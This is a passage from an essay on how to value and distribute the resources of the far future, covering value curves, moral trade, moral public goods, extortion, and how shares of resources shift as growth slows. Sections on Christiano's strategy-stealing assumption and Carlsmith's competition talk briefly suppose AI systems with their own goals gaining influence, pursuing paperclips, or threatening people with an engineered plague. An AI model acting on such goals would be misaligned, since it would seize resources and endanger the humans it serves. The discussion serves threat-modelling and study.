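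Much also depends on how we combine good and bad. If v is a curve with a ceiling, g is the amount of good and b is the amount of bad, we could apply the curve to each separately, giving v(g) + v(−b), or subtract first, giving v(g − b). Suppose outcome A has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and outcome B has 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose also that v(x) = x/(x + 1) for x ≥ 0, and v(−x) = −v(x). If we apply the curve separately, A scores 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and B scores 5/6, or about 0.83, so B is better. If we subtract first, A scores 9/10 and B still scores 5/6, so A is better.

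Counting good and bad separately gives even a little suffering great weight. If one unit is one star system, a single star system of misery cancels half the value of the best possible future, however well people use the other 10<sup>22</sup>. Subtracting the bad from the good first avoids this but leads to what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". A universe with a million galaxies of joy and a million of misery has a value of zero, and adding one happy star system raises its value to half that of the best possible future.

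A low ceiling on good therefore doesn't give a party with a small guaranteed share a reason to stop caring about the other 99.9%. The party may get nearly all the good it wants from its own 10<sup>19</sup> star systems, but if it counts good and bad separately, one star system of misery anywhere else would undo half of that. It might have more reason to worry about other people's resources than a party with linear values, which would consider one bad star system among 10<sup>22</sup> negligible. It wouldn't need to own those resources, though, because a reliable ban on creating misery would be enough.

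Moorhouse and MacAskill think near-best futures are easy to reach only on a narrow range of views, those that subtract bad from good and then put a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. They find these views implausible, largely because of intuitions about strange cases such as scale tipping. The belief they reject, that a wonderful future around a few stars is most of what we could hope for, is also an intuition. In draft work that allows for uncertainty about morality, MacAskill gives bads such as suffering only moderate extra weight, estimating that they should count for perhaps four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness.

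### What people want

How good an outcome is differs from how much people want it. People could want ever more galaxies even if extra galaxies did no good, or want little even if value kept rising in proportion to resources. Whether a party should mind a smaller share depends on how value grows with resources, while how people's wants grow helps predict how they will use their shares.

Economists call preferences of the form U = f(x) + g(y) "quasilinear", where f levels off and g doesn't. Such preferences led MacAskill and Assadi to consider whether the very rich would put nearly all their money into moral causes. But g doesn't have to represent a moral want.

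Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) works through an example with three wants. "Basics" are personal goods such as food and shelter. "Self-sims" are computer simulations of oneself, or of people living according to one's own culture. "Consensium" is something that everybody values, such as new civilisations full of joy and adventure. A person who spends x dollars on basics and y on self-sims, in a world that spends g in total on consensium, gets:

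u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)g

After someone has spent x dollars on basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. Beyond that point, a dollar adds more value if spent on self-sims. Someone who owned the world's entire wealth of $100 trillion would therefore spend $400 on basics and the rest on self-sims.

Someone who always values a dollar of self-sims 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium would spend nothing on consensium, however rich they became, even though their desire for it never levels off. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on the wants that diminish least. If several wants don't diminish at all, they spend all of it on the strongest, which may be moral or selfish. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that a person might want 2,000 identical blissful copies of themselves exactly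 twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to their own image while knowing that these benefit nobody else.

People may not have quasilinear preferences at all. Forethought notes that when people learn that certain charities do huge amounts of good per dollar, they very rarely move money from their private wants to those charities. They behave as if they had decided to spend a fixed fraction of their income on good causes, however much good the money does. Someone with preferences of the form U = 0.94 ln x + 0.06 ln y would spend 6% on good causes (y) at every level of wealth. Billionaires now give away about 6% of the estimated return on their wealth. If their preferences stayed like this, moral causes would get 6% of their galaxies rather than nearly all of them.

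Wants that are easy to satisfy in one person add up across many. If the $100 trillion were split evenly among 10 billion people, each would have $10,000 and would still spend $400 on basics. Together they would spend $4 trillion on basics, compared with $400 for a single owner. For many preferences with diminishing returns, Forethought finds that a single ruler would spend more on shared causes than a large population that couldn't coordinate, because satisfying one person's private wants takes less money.

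A want for a definite amount, such as at least $4 trillion, can be satisfied for everyone if there is enough wealth, but some wants can be satisfied only for some people, however much there is. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of wanting to be richer than as many other people as possible. Someone with this want gets less and less from extra wealth as the number of richer people falls, and wants no more once they are the richest. But if two people both want to be the richest, each needs more than the other, and no number of galaxies is enough for both. Growth in the total then doesn't make up for a falling share. Their contest needn't use up many resources, however. If they compete to own a famous valley on Earth, they may bid whole galaxies for it, but the seller can then use the galaxies for something else.

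### What people report

Some evidence on the shape of the curve comes from a survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, which MacAskill and Assadi describe. It asked people how many times more intense the most intense experience of their lives was than the second most intense. Over half said at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. This suggests that the best experiences may be far better than ordinary good ones, and perhaps that even better ones are possible.

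Research on perception gives some support to the view that extra resources add less and less value. Our sense of how bright, loud or heavy something is grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, a pattern known as the Weber–Fechner law, and pleasant feelings may follow it too. Some kinds of experience can still be far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

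MacAskill and Assadi also took straw polls, for which they give no figures, and found that people generally would not accept a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They acknowledge that people may have refused simply because they did not want to die. To reduce that problem, they offer a thought experiment in which nobody dies. You choose between ten years that are continuously as good as the best moments of your life so far, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. If the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as your best moments, the three days would be the better choice. They think most people would prefer the ten good years, or at least be unsure.

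All this evidence concerns how much value can fit into one life. It would help us estimate how much better the best use of a star is than an ordinary use, but it is little help in judging whether a second star adds as much as the first. Even if pleasure levels off steeply in each person, a thousand equally happy people could still be a thousand times as good as one. We may also fail to imagine how good a life could be. MacAskill and Assadi point out that we didn't evolve for well-being. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which may be why terrible pain is so much easier to cause than rapturous joy. Other kinds of mind might have joys as extreme as our pains.

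### Weighing the curves

Nobody knows which curve is right, so a careful party would put some confidence in each. The obvious method is to scale each curve so that having nothing scores 0 and having everything scores 1, then average the scores, weighted by confidence. With a third of its confidence in each of the three curves, a party would value its 0.1% share at (0.001 + 0.864 + 1)/3, or about 62% of the value of having everything.

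Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate the value of the common-sense utopia by averaging over three utilitarian theories. Under the theory with no ceiling on value, the utopia has 0.0001 of the value of the best feasible future. Under each of the two theories with a ceiling, it has 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia would be as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

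This method assumes that the same amount is at stake on every curve. Suppose instead that the first galaxy is worth 1 on every curve. Owning everything is then worth 2 on the logarithmic and bounded curves, but 10<sup>11</sup> on the linear one. The 0.1% share is worth about 1.7 on the logarithmic curve, 2 on the bounded one and 10<sup>8</sup> on the linear one. The linear curve now dominates the average, so the share is worth about 0.1% as much as owning everything, rather than 62%. The result would be much the same even if the party had only one-in-a-million confidence in the linear curve.

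Both scales face serious objections. The first makes every theory agree about the value of the best feasible future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the size of that future depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using this scale to compare two policies of known size should then have given the theory without a ceiling less than a billionth of its previous weight. That seems absurd, since learning that there is more to gain is no reason to ignore the theory on which size matters most.

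If we let theories differ greatly in their stakes, extreme theories dominate the expected value. MacAskill and Assadi consider a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than typical uses. If we give it extra weight for that reason, we should also consider a theory on which the best use is a hundred thousand times better, and another on which it is ten billion times better. It seems unreasonable to be a hundred times more confident in each theory than in the next. But if we aren't, the expected value grows without limit, much as in the St Petersburg game.

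Some philosophers want to scale theories so that value varies equally across possible outcomes on each one, which means no theory has higher stakes in general than any other. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is more plausible than matching the best and worst futures. They also try comparing theories in pairs. Suffering seems to be as bad on a theory with a ceiling on value but no floor as it is on a fully linear theory, and happiness seems to be as good as it is on a theory with both a ceiling and a floor. These comparisons put all three theories on one scale, where the linear theory has the highest stakes.

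The choice of method for comparing theories can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious policy, which gives a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction, with an ambitious one, which gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If all the theories agree about the gap in value between extinction and the best future, the cautious policy is much better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If value varies equally on each theory, the cautious policy is only slightly better. On the scale they build from pairs, the ambitious policy is much better. They tentatively conclude that linear values should get more weight than the obvious method gives them, at least when every option is better than extinction. Philosophers haven't agreed on a method, and some doubt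 that comparisons between theories mean anything.

A party that already controls a great deal can avoid much of this dispute by dividing its resources. If it put 0.1% towards satiable values and 99.9% towards linear ones, it would do well on all three curves without needing a common scale. A party deciding whether to let its share fall to 0.1% can't do the same. If it accepts the smaller share and linear values turn out to be right, it will have given up almost everything, and the rival methods give different weights to that possibility.

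## Whether a small share can get most of what it wants by trade

A party could also get what it wants by trading, rather than relying on its own resources or hoping that others happen to use theirs well. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. Some museums and sentimental collectors won't sell, but most owners would rather have his money, so he could get most of the coins while controlling a tiny fraction of the world's wealth. If a party with 0.1% of all resources could do the same with galaxies, the size of its share might not matter much.

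### Trading with people who disagree with you

Moral trade is an exchange that leaves each party thinking the world is better by their own moral view. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants animals to suffer less, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities, but he eats meat because it is a bit more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. Without changing each other's minds, they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in return for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

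People can trade even when they want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would cancel out, so both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. This can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. In Rebecca's view, Christopher's donation would then cancel only half of hers, leaving the equivalent of $500 for her side. She should therefore agree to the deal if she thinks money does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in her campaign, and the same goes for Christopher.

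A few people have tried this. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of voters look for strangers in other states to swap votes with. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to pair donations to the Republicans with equal donations to the Democrats and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before it made any trades, presumably because of the rules on political donations.

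Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which she could check, or they could each put down a deposit they would lose by cheating. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. No contract can settle that, and Paul himself may not know. Partly for this reason, Ord doubts that moral trade could ever bring gains as large as ordinary trade does. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about the distant future, when superintelligent assistants could find deals easily and write contracts that nobody could break. That would deal with secret meat-eating, but it is less clear how it would show what Paul would have done without the deal.

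### One galaxy for the many and the rest for the few

Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that most people have common-sense values, which the common-sense utopia would almost fully satisfy, and that a small group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take every other galaxy within reach. The majority would have far more stars than their utopia needs, and the utilitarians would give up only about one 20-billionth of what they could have. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one was much smaller than the other.

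How much the utilitarians can buy depends on how little the majority cares about other galaxies. Suppose the utilitarians start with 0.1% of everything, including 0.1% of the Milky Way, and the majority values all the other galaxies together at a hundredth of the Milky Way. By trading away their slice of the Milky Way, the utilitarians could get at most a tenth of the other galaxies (0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1), and less if the majority bargained hard. A tenth would raise their share of the accessible universe from 0.1% to about 10%, a hundredfold gain but far from everything. The same slice could buy all the other galaxies only if the majority valued them at no more than about a thousandth of the Milky Way.

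The deal works because the two groups value different places. Other differences can help too:

- **Time.** People who want to benefit those alive today may sell distant claims cheaply for goods they can use soon.
- **Risk.** Nobody may be able to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group would rather have a sure thing near home, while a group with linear values would accept the risk for a large enough prize.
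- **Kinds of resource.** One group may want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their star, and another may want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that people who see little value in extra resources beyond some point will trade away most of their resources, giving up risky claims far away for safe ones near Earth. They could end up with a tiny share of the universe by choice and be happy with it.

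A small party can also pay others to stop causing harm that they don't particularly want to cause. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggested that if people could make such agreements more easily, those who care about animals might be able to pay to end factory farming, though perhaps not all animal farming. Meat-eaters want meat, and the suffering is only a side effect, so they might lose little if much of it were prevented. Similarly, a minority that cares about digital beings might be able to pay indifferent owners to give those beings much better lives.

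### When both sides want every galaxy

Trade is much less useful between two parties with linear values who want to make different things from the same matter, because neither has any to spare. They can gain only if they find a hybrid good, something that both value highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of one party that wants bliss and another that wants wisdom. The two might agree to create beings who are very blissful and very wise.

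Suppose two parties each own one galaxy. Without a deal, each gets one galaxy's worth of what it wants. If they instead fill both galaxies with the hybrid, and each thinks the hybrid is a fraction *h* as good as its own ideal, each gets 2*h* galaxies' worth. The deal is therefore worth making only if *h* is more than a half. Even a perfect hybrid, with *h* = 1, only doubles what each party gets.

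A party with a small share could gain more than that in principle. If it holds 10% and its rival holds 90%, a perfect hybrid would give it ten times what it had. But the rival would gain only a ninth, and a slightly imperfect hybrid would reduce even that. Suppose *h* is 0.8. The small party could put all its resources into the hybrid, and the rival could add 40% of the total. The rival would then have 50% for its own ideal and would value the hybrid at 0.8 × 50% = 40%, which leaves it at 90%, where it started. The small party would have gone from 10% to 40%, the most it could get, but only if the rival accepted a trade that gained it nothing. If *h* were 0.6, the most the small party could get would be 15%.

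MacAskill doubts that hybrids this good are common. He told 80,000 Hours that the best things by a utilitarian's measure are probably much better than things only slightly different. Two utilitarians with different ideas of happiness might each think the other's version had a tenth of the value of their own, or none. A good hybrid is even harder to achieve with more parties. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require a hybrid nearly ideal by a hundred different measures at once.

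Similar values can even make trade harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who both care about worship but serve different gods, and a third who cares about the environment. The two worshippers can't build one temple that suits them both, though they seem to have more in common. Each probably has more to gain from a deal with the environmentalist.

A small party with linear values therefore needs most other people not to have them. People content with a little can sell the rest, but everyone with linear values will want to buy it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up something like 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. By that estimate, if one person in a thousand is an altruist, about one in a hundred of the people who want ever more resources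 will be.

If all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of all people do. Suppose that everyone starts with an equal share, and that this tenth buys nearly all the galaxies in equal portions. The altruists' share would rise tenfold through trade, from 0.1% of the galaxies to about 1%. The other 99% would go to people who might want galaxies for a collection or for monuments to themselves.

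The guess could easily be wrong in either direction. Few people today have values that extend to the whole cosmos, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists, so altruists might make up more than 10 in *N*. But great wealth and long reflection might give far more people linear preferences. If nearly everyone had them, there would be hardly anyone to buy from, and the altruists' share would stay at 0.1%. The altruists might also disagree with each other about what to do with their galaxies.

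### A million galaxy owners

Another kind of trade, over moral public goods, works best when everyone has linear values. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, but each would rather have others pay for. According to Forethought, the economist Milton Friedman first identified this problem. He observed that we might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did too, but not otherwise.

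In Forethought's model, by MacAskill with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can use for self-sims or for consensium, the good that everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own self-sims 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and doesn't care about anyone else's self-sims. If a galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to each person, people who decide alone choose self-sims and get 1,000 each. If everyone switches to consensium, each person gets 1,000,000, because they value all million galaxies. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own measure, without having become less selfish.

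If there are *n* owners and each values self-sims *r* times as much as consensium, each person gets *r* by acting alone and *n* if everyone switches to consensium. Switching therefore multiplies what each person gets by *n*/*r*, so it helps only if *n* is greater than *r*. If *r* is 1,000, for example, 1,000 owners would gain nothing by switching, and 500 owners would each lose half of what they had.

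The same condition applies to the 10 billion people who shared $100 trillion. Deciding separately, they spent nothing on consensium because they valued a dollar of self-sims 5 billion times as much. Suppose they instead vote on a rule that binds everyone. An extra dollar from each person puts $10 billion into consensium, which is worth 10<sup>10</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 0.05 to each of them, while a dollar of self-sims is worth only 0.025. Everyone would therefore vote to stop buying self-sims and to cut their spending on basics from $400 to $100, where a dollar of basics is also worth 0.05. Consensium would get $99 trillion instead of nothing. With only 4 billion people, an extra dollar from each would be worth 0.02 to each voter, so they would keep buying self-sims.

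Nobody knows what the real ratio would be. The model's authors think a few thousand or a few million is quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

### Why it helps if nobody has a large share

If parties own different amounts, each has its own break-even point. Suppose there are *G* galaxies and a party owns a share *s* of them. It gets *r* × *s* × *G* from its own self-sims, or *G* if everyone switches to consensium, so it gains from the switch only if *s* is less than 1/*r*. When *r* is 1,000, any party with more than 0.1% of the galaxies does better by refusing. A party with 1% would value its own self-sims ten times as much as a universe full of consensium, and a sole ruler would value them a thousand times as much.

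Someone with a millionth of the galaxies would be delighted with the deal, and so would someone with a billionth. If everyone joined, both would get the same value, because each cares about the total amount of consensium rather than how much of it their own share produced. In this model, a person with a small share has little to fear if everyone else has a small share too, but someone with a large share may have no reason to join.

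A person who wants only consensium has even more to gain. With one galaxy in a million, they can get a millionth of what they want by themselves, and all of it if everyone switches. If they can help bring about a general agreement, that would be a better use of their time than increasing their own holding tenfold. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor conclude that power should be spread widely, perhaps among millions or billions of people, as long as those people can coordinate.

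### Who pays, and for what

Coordination is difficult because each owner does best when everyone else switches and they don't. If the other 999,999 owners switch, the last one gets 1,000,000 by joining them, but 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999 by sticking with self-sims. Every owner has the same incentive, and if they all stick with self-sims, each gets 1,000.

Governments usually deal with this by taxing everybody. MacAskill and his co-authors had hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts good enough to replace taxes, but they found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about consensium, and could then refuse to pay for it without lying. MacAskill noted in the interview that everyone might do this, leaving nobody who wanted the shared good. He and his co-authors therefore favour a wide spread of power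 and a government that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. This has a drawback for small minorities, whose taxes may pay for things they don't care about while their own favourite causes get nothing.

The result also depends on people's preferences. People who give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes will give the same with or without a deal. And if everyone wants a certain amount of private goods before they spend anything on consensium, those amounts add up, so even with perfect coordination, ten billion people may spend less on it than a single ruler would. Across the kinds of preference examined, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading resources more widely sometimes did.

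People might also agree on something narrower than consensium. Suppose that nationalists value benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as consensium, and that they have a billion compatriots who agree, in a world of 10 billion people. A deal among the nationalists is worth 1 billion × 100 = 100 billion to each of them, while a deal with the whole world is worth 10 billion, so they will choose their nation. Someone outside all the large groups could then gain nothing even though nearly everyone was cooperating.

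Even a goal that everyone shares can be worthless or harmful. Forethought's examples include punishing wrongdoers too harshly, which would make things worse, and leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves, which it counts as having no value. The wilderness group would disagree about the reserves. Forethought expects the benefit to outweigh the harm overall, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But the model shows only that people get more of what they agree on, so anyone whose idea of the good is unusual has less reason to welcome that result.

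A more speculative version needs neither a government nor a wide spread of power. On some theories of rational choice, people should treat their own decisions as evidence about what vast numbers of similar minds elsewhere in a very large universe will decide. This could give even a dictator a reason to fund what all those minds value. MacAskill was excited by this idea but says he wouldn't put much weight on it.

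### Threats

If people will pay others to stop doing harm, somebody may start doing harm to be paid. Ord gives the example of a person who starts eating meat hoping that vegetarians will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this could use up a good part of the gains from moral trade in some areas, but he isn't worried that it would make things worse overall, because people would stop offering to pay if they believed it did more harm than good.

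That reassurance doesn't apply to threats, since the victim of a threat hasn't offered anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she will use them for things he doesn't value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed, which neither side has to think about the other after an ordinary trade.

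In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill called this kind of extortion his biggest worry about a future in which many groups hold power and trade with one another. There is little public research on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

A small holder with wide moral concerns is especially exposed to extortion. Suppose that Bob has 0.1% of all resources, that Alice has 10%, and that Bob thinks a star system full of suffering is as bad as one full of happiness is good. Alice could cancel out all the good Bob could do with his star systems by filling 1% of hers with suffering. If he thinks suffering is ten times as bad as happiness is good, she would need to fill only 0.1%. Bob could do little to her in return, and he may not be willing to try, since Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the right moral view may be less inclined to make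 threats. Such people could lose most of their resources through extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

Bob is vulnerable to extortion because he cares about what happens on everybody's stars and controls so few of them. Someone who cared only about what happened in their own valley would be harder to extort, except by threatening the valley.

Threats could also undo gains that otherwise look safe. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if nobody carried out threats, trade could lead to a mostly-great future on every kind of moral view they consider except the linear ones. If even a small but meaningful amount of resources went to carrying out threats, they think a mostly-great future would be unlikely on any view that gives bad things much more weight than good things. The same is true of views that put a ceiling on value and count good and bad separately. If such a view also has a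 floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, the future would probably reach both, and its total value would be zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore want people to try hard to prevent threats, even if it requires large sacrifices, but they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that could prevent them, or that it would last. For someone in Bob's position, such a system would probably be worth more than a somewhat larger share. If he doubled his holding to 0.2%, Alice could still cancel out everything he did with 2% of hers.

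### What a small holder needs before it can trade

To trade, a small holder must have something that others want. The utilitarians could get distant galaxies because they had a slice of the Milky Way to offer in exchange. If they had held claims only to distant galaxies, which the majority hardly cared about, they would have had almost nothing to offer. A vote can also be traded if it is sometimes decisive. Ord mentions independent senators who hold the balance of power and support several of the government's major bills in return for the one policy they care about most.

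The law must also let the holder do what it wants with the things it buys. A majority could ban something it doesn't particularly value but a minority values most. Utilitarians, for example, might own most of the universe but be forbidden to create the experiences they thought best. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if only a few people have any power, there may be nobody to make deals on behalf of the right values.

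It may be important to bargain early. While people are still fairly poor by future standards, they may settle for things that take few resources to provide, such as safety, comfort and a long life, and let others have the distant galaxies. Once they have those things, any further wants may be linear in resources, meaning that they value each extra galaxy as much as the last, and they will ask for galaxies instead.

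Finally, the terms of any deal depend on what will happen without one. As Ord explains, people who are free to refuse won't accept a trade they consider worse than no trade. Suppose that the wilderness group wants to keep a valley wild. If the group owns the valley, the neighbours will have to make a good offer before they can build there. If the neighbours own it, the group will have to pay them to leave it alone. And if the neighbours can take whatever the group has, the group will have to accept almost any terms, because it would otherwise lose everything. A party with 0.1% of all resources can therefore bargain properly only if it will keep that share after refusing a deal.

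## Whether today's shares, and a guaranteed small one, would last

Bargaining power, like any other long-term use of a share, depends on keeping the share. People who mind a falling share and people who are content with a small one both assume that shares will last, but their assumptions are hard to reconcile.

If wars, markets and changing values keep redistributing resources for thousands of years, the wilderness group loses little long-term influence when its share falls from 10% to 1%. It would probably have lost those nine percentage points eventually, or it might still win them back. But it can't count on keeping the 1% either. If shares freeze instead, the 1% is safe, but the nine points are gone for good. Anyone who claims both that the group's loss will matter little in the long run and that its small share is guaranteed has to explain why small shares would last when large ones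 don't.

### How slightly slower growth adds up

A party's share can dwindle to almost nothing even if nobody takes anything from it. Suppose a party holds 1% of all resources, and its holdings grow one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's. If growth compounds continuously, its share falls to about 0.37% after 100 years and about 0.00005% after 1,000. The party could still grow richer throughout.

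Slightly worse investments, slightly higher spending or more caution about risk could each cause a gap of one percentage point. Guaranteeing a party a fixed fraction of all resources therefore takes much more than protecting it from theft. To hold a party at 0.1% despite such a gap, the others would have to give it about 0.001% of all resources every year. They would hardly notice the loss, but the transfers would have to continue for as long as the gap lasted.

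### Why the growth has to end

If the reachable universe is finite, steady percentage growth has to stop, and it would stop early in the life of a civilisation that could last for billions of years. An economy that started with one star system and grew 2% a year by using more stars would need all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable systems after about 2,600 years. Getting 10<sup>30</sup> times as much out of each star would keep it growing at that rate for only about 3,500 more years.

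Once nobody can grow, no one can gain a larger share by growing faster than others. Shares may still change if parties trade, fight, give things away or use up their fuel at different speeds. If none of that happens on a large scale, everyone keeps whatever share they had when growth stopped.

How far a slow-growing party falls behind by then depends on the ratio of its growth rate to everyone else's. If the others' holdings multiply by *G*, and the party grows at a fraction *f* of their rate, its holdings multiply by *G*<sup>*f*</sup>. Suppose *G* is 10<sup>22</sup>, the others grow by 5% a year and the party grows by 4%, so *f* is 0.8. A party that started with 1% of the total ends up with about 0.00004%. If the others instead grow by 2% and the party by 1%, the gap is still one percentage point, but *f* is only 0.5 and the party ends up with a ten-trillionth of the total.

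That distinction matters even to people who want little. In the 5% case, 0.00004% of 10<sup>22</sup> star systems is about 400,000 for each of ten billion people. In the 2% case, ten people would have to share one star system. They could still live comfortably, but their guarantee would have shrunk from a billion star systems each to a tenth of one.

Space settlement probably wouldn't look like steady compounding, since a few early expeditions might claim most of the stars. Shares may then depend most on growth before those expeditions leave.

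### Copying what the winners do

A party might avoid falling behind by doing whatever its rivals do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts from a world in which AI systems with their own goals control 1% of resources and humans control 99%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1%, and every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI systems, then by symmetry all hundred parties should expect equal influence in the end. Humans should therefore expect to keep their 99%.

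The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, which matters because people don't yet know what they ultimately want. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain games can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could have used it instead.

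The assumption is most plausible for making money. An AI that works for people can invest just as well as an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and use the profits for people instead. The assumption is less plausible for politics, where a parliament's obscure rules might favour one set of values in a way that supporters of other values can't imitate.

The assumption also helps a small party much less than a large one. Christiano points out that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the other way around. People with 99% of the influence can split into 99 groups that each do what a rival with 1% does. The rival can't copy a strategy that depends on size, such as working mainly with people who share its values, which only works if there are enough of them. If the other 99% is itself divided among many small rivals, the small party is on equal terms with them, at least until they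 join forces. The assumption is therefore a better reason to expect a dominant group to keep its position than to expect a tiny guaranteed share to survive beside one.

Christiano treats the assumption as a good enough approximation to start from, though he doesn't think it is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build very capable AI before they learn to make it pursue the goals they choose. If every such AI pursued paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for people who wanted paperclips and a terrible one for everyone else.

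Another is that people want things besides influence over the distant future. If the AI devotes all of its 1% to long-term influence and people devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment (0.01 ÷ 0.109). Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might partly reverse by taxing savers. The AI's share rises no further as long as both sides' investments grow equally fast.

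Copying also fails when surprise is essential. One reader of the essay argued that, with current weapons, a group bent on destroying humanity might have a high chance of success with even 0.25% of the world's resources. It would stay hidden until it was ready to strike, and the people who hold the other 99.75% can't launch a surprise attack on an enemy they don't know about. They could perhaps stop such groups from forming, and Christiano notes that a majority can often prevent a minority from doing something instead of copying it.

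### Rivals who want only to expand

In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith asked whether good values could survive competition even if people learned to make AI pursue whatever goals they chose. He set aside conflicts that leave everyone needlessly worse off, such as wasteful races for space, because everyone has a reason to agree to stop. He worried more about rivals who have an advantage simply because of what they value.

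His main example was agents he called locusts, a name he came to regret. They want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and have no other use for what they gain. Suppose that burning up most of a galaxy gets a fleet to the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people wouldn't do this, nor would an AI that wanted to fill it with paperclips, so the two could agree to go more slowly. A locust would burn the galaxy and could not be part of such an agreement, because it wants to burn galaxies. To keep up, the utilitarian would have to burn galaxies too, and would then have nothing left to fill with happy people.

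Less exotic rivals may have advantages as well:

- **Moral constraints.** People who refuse to lie or steal can't copy those who are willing to. The most effective way to win might also involve suffering or tyranny, which only some of the competitors would mind.
- **Fragile bodies.** Anyone who wants to keep biological humans alive has to protect them. An AI without that concern could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people could not make the same threat in return. They might have others, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure.
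- **Persuasion.** It may be easier to win people over to a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to values that are hard to put into words. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with outsiders, but most would find that a very high price.
- **Haste.** Agents who don't stop to ask whether they are making a mistake can move sooner than those who do, even if they would regret it on reflection.

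A party that doesn't care what its successors value could have a more lasting advantage, because it can spread without checking every copy, colony and new generation for drift in values. Countries have often lost control of their colonies and still had an enormous influence on the world through them. A party that wants its values to survive has to check, and if that slows its growth by even one percentage point a year, its share would fall from 1% to 0.00005% in a thousand years.

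A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that differences like these could favour either side. Many bad value systems also have rules their followers won't break, or vulnerable beings to protect. Carlsmith conceded that he was choosing whichever rival made the problem worst. Good values probably have a disadvantage against some possible rival, but that disadvantage matters only if such a rival appears and grows strong.

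A future full of locusts might still have some value. They would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would be highly intelligent. If every sufficiently sophisticated mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, that future would contain a great deal of consciousness. Carlsmith considers this an open question, but he still thinks the chance that unconstrained competition would be terrible is high enough that we shouldn't simply allow it.

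### What an attack across space would cost

How much harm locusts could do depends heavily on whether a star system is easier to defend than to conquer. One reader of the transcript put the chance that it is at perhaps 80%, and concluded that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The reader reasoned that everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever gets to a star first can hold it by devoting a small part of its resources to defence, unless an attacker is willing to use far more.

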